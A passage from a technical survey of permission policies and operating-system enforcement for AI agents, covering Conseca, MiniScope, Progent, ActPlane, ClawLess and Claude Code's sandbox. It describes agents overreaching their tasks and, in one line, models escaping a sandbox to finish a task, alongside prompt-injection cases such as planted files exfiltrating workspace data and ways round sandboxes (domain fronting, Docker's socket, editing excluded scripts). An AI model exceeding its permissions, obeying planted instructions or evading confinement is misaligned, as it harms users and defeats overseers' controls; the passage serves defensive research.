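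Of the system-observable policies, 26.4% contained everything needed to write a rule. For example, "Never push to main directly" names both the action and the branch. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full test suite. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as an instruction not to update dependencies without approval. In total, 73.6% needed project or task context to become enforceable rules, compared with 95% among policies that depend on several actions.

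The sample favoured recent projects that involve AI agents, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. But the result fits Dana's request, in which the meaning of "old" depends on the task and the meaning of "test data" depends on the project. Rules written in advance would cover only the self-contained policies. Zheng and colleagues therefore have the agent write the concrete rules and the operating system enforce them. The agent cannot change rules set by a higher authority.

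### Deriving a policy from the request

*Contextual policies.* *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that uses a language model to write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request, the tool documentation, and context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, this context includes email addresses and file and folder names, but not email contents. An ordinary program then checks every action against the policy, so text the agent reads later cannot change the rules.

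For example, a user named Alice asks the agent to read unread work email and respond to anything urgent. The generated policy allows the agent to send a message if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids deletion and gives a plain-language reason for each rule. The recipient rule is slightly wrong because the sample patterns match text anywhere in the argument, so an address ending in "@work.com.example.net" would also pass.

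Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent on 20 tasks on a simulated computer, with five trials each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. With a fixed policy that prohibited all changes, it completed none. They also planted an email asking for messages about security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

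Conseca trusts the user's request, the developer's choice of trusted context, the model that writes the policy, and the checking program. Choosing the context can be difficult. File names may be safe to include on a personal computer, but on Dana's machine Omar could create a file whose name contains an instruction. Excluding too much is also a problem, because if a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the model can't determine which actions to allow without reading the email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an agent under an attacker's influence could anticipate the policy and combine several permitted actions into a harmful sequence.

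*Permissions for a plan.* MiniScope, by contrast, does not use a language model to choose permissions. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the permission groups that online services already publish, known as scopes. A scope might allow a program to read a calendar, or to read and change it. MiniScope treats one scope as broader than another if it allows all the same operations and more. The agent submits a plan, which is a list of the calls it intends to make, and the system finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all:

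minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that at least one chosen scope covers each call

Here x(v) is 1 if the system chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and each scope is weighted by the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always give the best result, because one slightly broader scope may replace several narrow ones. For 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations, more than one branch of the hierarchy can authorise the call.

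If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope asks for them. Suppose a user tells the agent to answer an email, and that email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent initially has read-only access. If it follows the instruction, its new plan needs permission to delete, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox, and the user can refuse.

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with language models asked to choose the minimum permissions for requests based on ten real applications. Commercial models found the best set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The "best" set is the one that allows the fewest operations, which is a crude measure of danger, since a scope that allows ten kinds of reading ranks as worse than one that allows a single kind of deletion. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out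 that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. For instance, a task might be possible either with permission to read every folder or with permission to read and change one folder. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so someone has to decide which is the smaller risk.

MiniScope treats the agent's model and the data that services return as untrusted. It treats the user's decisions as trusted and relies on each service behaving as documented. It doesn't restrict what an agent does within a granted scope, so it won't stop an agent with permission to send mail from sending the wrong message to the wrong person.

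Progent's policy model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and may propose changes during the task as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Later it restricts the posts to one recipient.

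Before a change takes effect, a solver, which is a program that decides questions of formal logic, compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent automatically applies policy changes that only narrow permissions. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. If another message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger and the policy model writes a policy that permits it, the solver will still detect that the new policy allows a call the old one did not. The set of permitted calls can therefore grow only when someone approves, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

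The 1.0% figure reported above comes from a setting where the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check offers no protection there, so the result depends on the policy model's judgement. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed, the attack success rate was 2.5%. It was zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow, for example, money transfers to arbitrary recipients.

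*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a stricter approach for coding agents. Its system turns a predicted grant into an upper limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any project text. Agents given part of the work can only get authority within that limit.

The three systems rely on different things:

| System | How it produces the policy | Information used | What must be right |
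|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | A language model writes it | The request, trusted context and tool documentation | The model's reading of the request and the choice of trusted context |
| MiniScope | A program calculates it | The agent's plan and the services' published scopes | The services' documentation and the user's approvals |
| Progent | A language model writes and updates it | The request at first, then tool results too | The first policy and the approval of expansions |

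### Rules that users write

Users know what they want from an agent, so one option is to let them write its permission rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this option with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning the agent did something the user hadn't asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

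One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The last group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved |
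|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the reviewing model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

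Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically. Participants' preference for "ask" is only partly explained by the broad categories, which meant that "never" would sometimes have blocked useful work. In the private information category, every action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no useful work, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask".

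Yan's study cannot explain why people with standing rules approved more of the overreach they saw. These participants saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", so the groups were not answering quite the same prompts. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after the random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. No participant risked real money or data.

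The study still weakens the case for user approval, which MiniScope and Progent's safest setting both rely on, because an "ask" rule is only as strict as the person who answers. Yan suggests that systems should learn narrower rules from repeated answers. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could offer to allow that recipient and continue to ask about new ones.

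### Choosing a plan within the grant

MiniScope calculates the least permissions for the plan it receives, but a different plan might need fewer. Zhou and Zhang therefore apply least privilege to the choice of plan as well. Let g be the user's goal and Π_q(g) the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

In words, it should choose a plan that does the job well enough and whose required permissions, A(π), all lie within the grant, G. Dana's agent might identify old test files by reading all their contents, or by looking only at names and dates. If names and dates are enough, the second plan is better, even though carrying out the first plan would require every permission in it.

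If several plans fit, the system can compare their access, disclosure, cost, and demands on the user's attention. Sometimes no plan is clearly safest, for instance when one reads sensitive files locally and another sends less sensitive ones to an outside service. If no plan fits, the agent can request a specific extension, offer a more limited result, or ask the user to clarify the goal.

Zhou and Zhang suggest giving an agent limited permission to explore when it cannot plan a task without doing so, and deciding on its other permissions afterwards. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that planners should also consider privilege when choosing actions, because a check at execution time comes after the agent has chosen a tool. Planning this way might reduce the excess privilege that Yang and colleagues measured.

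### Losing restrictions in translation

A correct policy can still fail if the system enforces only part of it. Suppose a user gives an agent permission to send a summary to Alice. The written policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then obtains a credential for the mail service, but the service only offers a general permission to send mail. The service checks the credential correctly, but it would also accept a different message to Bob.

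Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. ℰ(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, for example by mapping an email address to its owner. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The implementation must allow only what the policy permits.

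In the mail example, ⟦P⟧ contains one kind of effect, sending S to Alice. With only the general credential, ℰ(M(P)) contains sending any content to any recipient. This includes sending a message to Bob, which is outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. It fails even if the agent never writes to Bob, because the condition concerns what the controls allow.

The system can fix this by keeping the credential from the agent and putting a checker in front of the mail service. The checker forwards a message only if the address belongs to Alice and the text matches S, so the allowed effects now fall within the policy. It might reject a harmless change to the layout of S, which wastes some work but does not break the condition. If the user wanted the summary sent only once, the sets must contain whole sequences of actions, because otherwise ten identical messages to Alice would all pass.

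The translation function α can be wrong too. Yan built a separate program in which a language model sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions. The experiment with participants did not use this program. In a test on 120 tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should not have. The rules were clear, but the program put some tools in the wrong categories.

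Zhou and Zhang propose effect contracts, explicit descriptions of what a tool may read, change and send, and to whom. A program could compare a contract with the policy before allowing a call. The check works only if the contract is complete and someone keeps it up to date. A tool may start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, and its old contract would then be inaccurate.

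### Verifying a policy that a model wrote

If a language model writes the policy, the uncertainty about the agent's behaviour may just move into the rules, and a checker will enforce a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises this uncertainty as an objection to model-predicted policies, because the policy is part of the trusted computing base, which therefore becomes probabilistic.

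Moving the uncertainty still helps, although the objection is right about what the checker can guarantee. A policy writer that reads only trusted text is harder for an attacker to influence than an agent that reads everyone's email. People and programs can also inspect a written policy before the agent starts, which they can't do for all the decisions the agent will make later. These advantages shrink when the policy model also reads untrusted tool results, as Progent's does during updates, because safety then depends on whoever approves the expansions.

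If a policy is written in a formal language, a solver could prove useful facts about it, such as that no call allowed by Dana's policy contains a path beginning with the results folder. Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that support this kind of reasoning when a task changes. For example, after their agent has commented on the GitLab issue, the user might ask the agent to summarise it. The system could start again with an empty context and a new policy, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. Otherwise, it has to work out how adding the new policy to the old one changes the agent's total rights, while untrusted text remains in the context.

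These proofs compare one formal policy with another, or with a formal requirement, so they do not show that the policy matches the user's words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment as the standard for that match, under which the user's text N and the policy P must lead to the same decision about every action in every reachable state. Nobody can check this directly, because natural language is ambiguous and any automatic judgement about what N means is probabilistic.

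The paper describes three research problems whose solutions might make the standard easier to meet. The first is to define the terms in the text, such as which files count as "sensitive" or which sites count as "trusted". The second is to restrict the form of the text and the policy enough that they can be compared reliably. The third is to build translators with a known limit on how far the policy can differ from the text, and to keep that limit as the task develops.

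The word "old" in Dana's policy is an example of the grounding problem. A model might interpret it as unchanged for 90 days, but Dana might mean data from before the last software release. A solver can confirm that the policy applies the 90-day limit consistently, but not that Dana wanted that limit. The system could show Dana which files the rule would let the agent remove, since a wrong file in that list is easier to notice than a wrong condition in a rule.

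## Enforcing rights on files, processes and network connections

If Dana approves the list of old test files, some mechanism still has to ensure that the agent deletes only those files. A deletion request passes through several layers of software before the disk changes, and a designer can put a check at any of them. The request takes a different form at each layer, so the information available to a check depends on where it is placed.

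### One deletion at three levels

Suppose Dana's agent can run commands, as most coding agents can. To delete one file, the model produces a tool call for the command tool to run `rm /project/testdata/run7.csv`. The tool passes this text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell starts a new process to run `rm`, which then makes an `unlink` system call, a request to the kernel to remove the name `run7.csv` from its folder.

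A checker at the tool-call level can read the tool's name and arguments. If it runs inside the agent's own software, it can also read Dana's request and everything the agent has read. But it can't monitor what a command does once the command starts. The agent could write a script called `cleanup.sh` in one call and run `sh cleanup.sh` in the next, and the second call wouldn't name the files the script acts on.

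A checker that reads the shell command cannot reliably determine what the command will do. The effect of `rm $OLD/*` depends on the value of a variable and on what the folder contains when the command runs, and a Python script can delete files without using `rm` at all. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes this weakness in a setting that lets chosen commands run outside its sandbox. An entry for `docker *` does not match `/usr/local/bin/docker` or a script that runs Docker internally. The mismatch is harmless there because the command stays in the sandbox, but a similar mismatch in a rule that forbids a command would let the command run.

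The shell fills in the variables before the system call reaches the kernel, and the kernel follows any links in the folder path. A check on the system call therefore covers `rm`, the script and the Python program. However, the kernel has no record of what Dana asked for, and the same `unlink` call could result from her request or from a note someone planted among the test files.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, call the distance between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level actions the semantic gap. In their example, a user asks an agent to reorganise some code, and a poisoned web page leads it to insert a backdoor. A monitor in the agent's software records a successful call to run a script, and one in the operating system records a shell process writing to a file, but neither record shows that the agent has departed from its task.

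AgentSight records the text that passes between an agent and its model, along with the system calls made by the agent's processes. It links the two records by process ancestry, by timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a response), and by matching file names or commands that appear in both. A second language model then checks the combined record for actions that don't fit the task. This makes it easier to detect an attack, but the check happens after the system calls have taken place.

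*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) compares several places to put a check that blocks an agent's actions before they run. A gateway between the agent and its tools receives structured calls, but it misses shell commands, local file access and direct network connections. A hook inside the agent's software has the most context, but code that reaches a tool by another route bypasses it. A kernel monitor is the hardest to bypass, but it cannot distinguish an email from other network traffic. Errico therefore recommends combining a higher-level check with kernel checks as a backstop for fixed prohibitions.

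*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a more radical change, an operating system that would withhold general system calls from the agent and create a narrow, single-use capability for each intent the agent declares. The paper argues that system calls such as opening a file or making a connection are individually neutral, but a process that can combine them freely can do far more than its task requires. Something still has to judge whether an effect matches the declaration, so the design has the same difficulty as a policy derived from a user's request.

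Some failures look like normal activity at the system-call level. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a malicious instruction inside a tool's response is well-formed data that breaks no rule about system calls. Similarly, a permitted file write remains permitted when its content comes from a corrupted entry in the agent's memory. Kernel checks can limit the resulting damage, but they can't identify the cause.

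### What an operating system can restrict

The oldest way to restrict a process is through its user account. On a Unix-like system, every process runs under an account, and each file has an owner, a group, and a mode that sets whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. To delete a file, a process generally needs write permission on the folder containing it. An administrator could give Dana's agent a separate account with write access to the test data folder only. If the agent keeps using Dana's account, removing write permission from the results folder achieves little, because that account owns the folder and the agent can change the mode back.

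Mandatory access control lets an administrator set rules that file owners cannot override. SELinux, one such system for Linux, labels processes and files and specifies which may interact. AppArmor, another, gives a program a profile that lists the file paths it may use.

A mount namespace gives a process its own view of the folder tree. Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, builds this view from folders that the user selects, some of them read-only. The process cannot name a file outside the view. Seatbelt, the sandboxing framework in macOS, instead leaves the folder tree unchanged and checks each operation against a profile. Landlock lets a Linux program restrict itself and any program it later starts, without administrator privileges. The program can add restrictions but cannot remove any.

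A seccomp filter limits which system calls a process may make. It can check the call's number and the values of its arguments. But a program supplies a path as the address of text in memory, which the filter cannot read. So the filter could stop Dana's agent from deleting anything, but it couldn't allow deletion in one folder and forbid it in another.

Containers combine namespaces with limits on memory and processor use, so that a group of processes appears to have a machine to itself. All containers on a machine still use the same kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's system calls itself. A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on virtual hardware, under the control of a program called a hypervisor.

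| Mechanism | What it restricts | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts and file modes | Reading, writing and executing files, by account | The kernel, the network, and all the account's other rights |
| Mandatory access control | Files and often network use, by program or label | The kernel and the folder tree |
| Mount namespace (bubblewrap) | Which files and folders a process can name | The kernel, and the network unless the user separates that too |
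| Seatbelt | File, network and other operations, by profile | The kernel and the folder tree |
| Landlock | File operations by folder and, in newer versions, some network connections | The kernel, and files that the process had already opened |
| seccomp filter | Which system calls a process may make | Everything that the remaining calls can reach |
| Container | Files, visible processes, network and resource use | The host's kernel and any host folders made available inside |
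| gVisor | The same as a container, plus most direct use of the host's kernel | A smaller part of the host's kernel, and any host folders made available inside |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside the virtual machine | The hardware, the hypervisor, and any host folders made available inside |

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 vulnerabilities reported over ten years in Docker, the best-known container system, including five rated above 9 on a 10-point severity scale. It counts one for containers with a second kernel, such as gVisor. These numbers exaggerate the difference if more people use and examine Docker, but the designs also suggest that a second kernel makes containers safer. A program in an ordinary container can attack any part of the host's kernel that its permitted system calls reach, while a program under gVisor must usually get past the second kernel first.

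### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox applies some of these mechanisms to the shell commands an agent runs. It uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, and the user has to turn it on.

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the folder where the user started the session, to a temporary folder, and to any folders the user has added. It can read almost every file on the computer, including those with passwords and keys, unless the user denies access to them. Even inside writable folders, the sandbox blocks changes to certain files, such as Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files, and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that could edit these files might give itself more permissions or leave behind code that later runs outside the sandbox.

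The defaults would not protect Dana's results if she started the agent in the project folder, because both the test data and the results would be writable. She could instead start it in the test data folder or add a rule that denies edits to the results. The rule would also restrict Claude Code's built-in editing tool, which runs outside the sandbox and follows permission rules. Neither choice would protect the test files that Omar's job still needs, because the sandbox can't express that condition either.

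The network restriction works even when programs don't cooperate. On Linux, a sandboxed command runs in a separate network namespace, and its only way to reach the outside is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested hostname against a list of allowed domains. The list is empty at first, and Claude Code usually asks the user before adding a domain. A program that ignores the proxy settings, as most database drivers do, can't connect even to an allowed host.

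By default, the proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might therefore bypass the proxy's restrictions through domain fronting, in which the visible part of a request names an allowed host but the encrypted part directs the request to a different host.

Every process that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits. When the agent runs `sh cleanup.sh`, the limits apply to the shell, the commands in the script, and any programs those commands start. The operating system enforces the limits on the running processes, so enforcement doesn't depend on a checker parsing the command's text correctly.

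The file and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could read Dana's private keys and send them away. The agent could also get around the network limits if there were no file limits, by altering a start-up file or another program that later runs outside the sandbox, where the proxy no longer restricts connections.

Because the operating system confines these commands, Claude Code can run most of them without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Users had been approving about 93% of prompts, and seeing fewer could help them make better decisions about those that remain. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. The reduction may be smaller for users whose work requires many network services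 or tools that don't run in the sandbox.

Several exceptions weaken the boundary. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, usually with approval from the user or a classifier. But if the user already has a rule allowing `curl` commands, for example, that rule also approves the unsandboxed retry without a prompt. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. Administrators can change both behaviours in settings.

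### Leaks through permitted routes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes several failures in which the isolation mechanisms worked as designed. One involved Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine. The machine could connect only to a short list of domains, including api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs to reach its model.

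An outside researcher showed how an attacker could use this connection. The attacker put a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace, and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list.

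Anthropic concluded that an entry on the list is better understood as a capability grant than as a filter on destinations, because it lets the agent use every function behind the domain. The agent was therefore authorized to upload files to any account there, much as the package registry gave agents extra authority in the OpenAI incident. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The company put the proxy there because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

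In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with an instruction to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that compare an action with the user's wishes had little basis for blocking it, because the instruction came from the user. A file limit that hid the credentials or a network limit that blocked the address would have prevented the leak in every attempt.

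Another group of failures came from steps running in the wrong order. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, but it used to read the folder's settings file before asking. An attacker could put a command in that file, and Claude Code would run it as soon as someone opened the project. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait until the user has answered before it processes any such files. Anthropic also warns that a program must find out where a link leads before it checks the path.

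In these products, the widely used components (the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp) held up while the code Anthropic wrote around them failed, possibly because attackers have had years to test those components. But Anthropic's code also had to decide which requests were legitimate, which is harder to get right than keeping one process away from another's files.

Anthropic also varies the strength of isolation with the user's expertise. A developer may be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Claude Code can ask about exceptions. Cowork's users often can't, so its boundary around files has to work without their judgement. Cowork can make a folder available as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The last would suit a results folder that an agent adds to, although the agent could presumably still replace the contents of existing files.

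### Enforcing rules about actions

A sandbox limits the resources a command can reach, but it cannot express rules about the order of actions, such as "run the tests before committing". When the kernel refuses a request, the program usually receives only a short error code such as "operation not permitted", so the agent has to guess what went wrong.

ActPlane, whose designers surveyed project instruction files, addresses both problems. It builds on eBPF, a Linux facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. Zheng and colleagues designed a short rule language for it, in which each rule names a source, an operation, an effect and a reason. A rule for Dana's agent might look like this:

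```
source AGENT = exec "dana-agent"
rule keep-results:
  block unlink "/project/results/**" if AGENT
  because "This task covers test data only. Leave results in place."
```

A compiler turns the rules into tables, which the program in the kernel checks whenever a process starts another program, opens or deletes a file, or makes a network connection. Suppose `cleanup.sh` includes a command to delete a results file. When the agent starts, ActPlane marks its process as AGENT. The mark passes to the shell that the agent launches and then to `rm`. When `rm` makes the `unlink` call, the kernel program finds the mark and the forbidden path and refuses the call before the file is deleted. The agent then receives the reason written in the rule.

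An ActPlane rule can block an operation, end the process or just send the agent a message. ActPlane ends the process after the operation has occurred, so this would not save a deleted file. It is more useful for stopping a compromised process from trying other methods.

ActPlane keeps state between events so that it can enforce rules about order. In one rule from a real project, an agent may commit code only if the tests have succeeded since the last change to a source file. The kernel program records when the test command finishes without an error, and later commits can go ahead. If the agent then edits a source file, the earlier test no longer counts, and ActPlane stops the next commit and tells the agent to run the tests again. The same mechanism can use labels on data to track which files a process has read.

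To let agents write their own rules without weakening anyone else's, ActPlane groups processes into domains, where a domain D inherits every rule of its parent:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

An agent can add to local(D), but it cannot remove or change anything it inherited, or create a mark that would satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. A checker in the kernel examines every proposed addition. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the agent may drop its own rules, but the rules its user or operator loaded before it started stay in force. Only these earlier rules can protect against a hostile agent, though the agent's own rules can help it avoid mistakes.

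Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules taken from real projects. For each rule, a language model produced two recorded runs that complied and three that broke the rule: one directly through a tool call, one through a script, and one through an operation hidden in another file. The researchers counted a violation as resolved if the checker caught it and the agent then complied. A language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers reviewed a sample.

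| Checker | Where it checks | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant work left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as a filter | Tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns | Tool call | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tools | Tool call | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | Kernel | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | Kernel | 86 | 58 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three checkers at the tool-call level, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine did when it gave no explanations. All the checkers performed similarly on direct violations. The difference came mainly from scripts and hidden operations, which made up two-thirds of the violations, so the advantage would be smaller for agents that mostly break rules directly.

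Explanations made the agent much more likely to comply after the engine caught a violation. It complied in 97.7% of those cases with an explanation and in only 31.4% without one. The engine caught about three-quarters of the violations either way. But explanations also increased the harm from bad rules. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 pieces of compliant work when it gave explanations and with one when it did not. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 to rules that were too broad. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent follows even a mistaken rule when it gets a clear explanation, but often finds another way to continue when it gets only an error code.

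A second test used 361 workplace tasks from the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, each of which requires an unsafe action, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. A language model read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the unsafe action in 78 of these, or 74%. In the other 28, the harm was in the text of a message, the content of a file, or a change inside a service that the kernel program did not observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

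These tasks suited the method because their descriptions often named the files or commands involved in the harm, so the rule writer could prohibit them. The result is weaker evidence of how the method would handle attacks that begin with a planted instruction, since the user's request wouldn't mention the harmful action.

ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% with 32 rules loaded. It slowed compilation of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, by 6.5% with 32 rules and by up to 8.4% with 100. No rule fired during these measurements. The slowdown is probably acceptable for most agents, which spend much of their time waiting for a model to respond.

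### Assuming a hostile agent

In ClawLess, Lu and colleagues make the harsher assumption that an agent can carry out sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and will eventually read something that makes it malicious. The agent therefore has no part in writing its rules. A developer specifies them in a formal language, and a compiler translates them into checks on system calls, with gVisor between the agent and the host.

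ClawLess divides the system into three scopes: the monitor, the agent, and a stricter sandbox for scripts that the agent downloads or writes. For every file, process or connection e, the permissions must satisfy

P(e, Sandbox) ⊆ P(e, Agent) ⊆ P(e, Monitor)

In ClawLess, a script can never have a right that the agent lacks. The agent may not execute the script itself and can only send it to the sandbox. ClawLess has an unusual permission called Visible, which lets an agent refer to a credential without reading it. Before the agent starts, a solver checks whether a proposed configuration breaks any of the general rules.

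If an agent needs both a sensitive file and the network, fixed permissions that allow both also let it copy the file into a message. ClawLess therefore allows rules that depend on time, so that an agent keeps its outgoing connections until it reads the sensitive file and then loses them for the rest of its run. ActPlane can enforce similar rules through its marks.

The evidence for ClawLess and ActPlane differs greatly, because Lu and colleagues report no measurements of ClawLess's speed, blocked attacks or completed tasks. ClawLess attaches its checks to a tracepoint, a place in the kernel where a program can observe a system call as it begins. It would need some further step to refuse the call, which the paper doesn't describe. ActPlane uses tracepoints to observe events and end processes, but relies on a different kind of hook to refuse an operation in advance. The ClawLess paper also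 excludes attacks that exhaust resources, so the design would not guarantee that Dana's agent leaves enough memory for Omar's job.

### The costs of confinement

To put all of Claude Code inside a sandbox, including its file tools and helper programs, a user has to list the project folder, the program's own configuration and temporary folders, and every network domain it needs. On macOS, Anthropic's tool for this checks its list of protected files at each write. On Linux, it builds most of the list at launch and does not protect sensitive files in a repository that the agent creates later. A user who tests a configuration on one system may wrongly assume that it gives the same protection on the other.

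Language models can reduce the work of writing rules. In the ActPlane study, a model translated 607 project policies into rules for about three cents each, and every rule compiled by the second attempt. But a rule that compiles may still be wrong, as in the 17 cases of mistaken interference. After the researchers gave the model evidence about the 28 violations that ActPlane had missed or failed to correct, revised rules resolved 26. The model had already seen those cases, so the improvement on new ones could be smaller.

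Confinement also blocks useful work. Docker and some file-watching tools do not run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Git can't replace a protected file when it merges changes. Users respond by making exceptions, and an exception can defeat the sandbox. A command excluded from the sandbox runs with all of the user's rights. If an excluded script is in the agent's working folder, the agent can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. Access to Docker's control socket also lets a sandboxed command get around its restrictions, because the socket connects it to the service that manages containers, which can act on the whole host.

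Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Cowork originally ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so the product became unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and kept code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies install on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

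Every mechanism in this section depends on a kernel or hypervisor that may contain flaws. ActPlane's rules offer no protection if an attacker gains control of the kernel, and Lu and colleagues note that an agent could find a description of an unpatched Docker vulnerability online and follow it. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task. Virtual machines and gVisor give an agent less to attack, and installing updates quickly shortens the time it can exploit a known flaw. Keeping valuable credentials out of the sandbox helps even after an escape, if the agent can't reach them on the host.

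## Enforcing rights on shared memory and devices

A sandbox is useful only if the programs inside it cannot read or write the memory of programs outside. Hardware checks memory accesses against tables that the kernel fills in, because programs read and write memory without making system calls that the kernel could check. Similar tables restrict devices that access memory without the processor's help.

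### Page tables

Programs use virtual addresses, which a part of the processor called the memory management unit (MMU) translates into physical addresses. The MMU maps memory in blocks called pages, often of 4,096 bytes, using a separate page table for each process. According to *Page Tables* in the Linux kernel documentation, a table entry typically holds the number of a physical page and permission bits that determine whether the process may read, write or execute the page's contents. The same virtual address can lead to different physical pages in two processes, and a process cannot reach a physical page that its table doesn't list.

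If a process uses an address without a valid page table entry or writes to a read-only page, the MMU triggers a page fault, which pauses the process and hands control to the kernel. Many faults are harmless. For example, the kernel, or a learned policy inside it, may have moved the page to slower storage, in which case the kernel fetches it back. But if the process has no right to make the access, the kernel sends a signal that usually ends the process.

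Suppose Dana runs a program that corrects values in a test file while Omar's job reads the same file. Both programs use the `mmap` system call to make the file's contents appear in their memory. The kernel keeps one copy of the data and adds an entry to each page table:

| Process | Virtual address | Physical page | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's program | 0x5000 | 0x00300 | read, write |
| Omar's job | 0x9000 | 0x00300 | read |

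Omar's job sees each correction as soon as Dana's program writes it, but gets a page fault if it tries to write.

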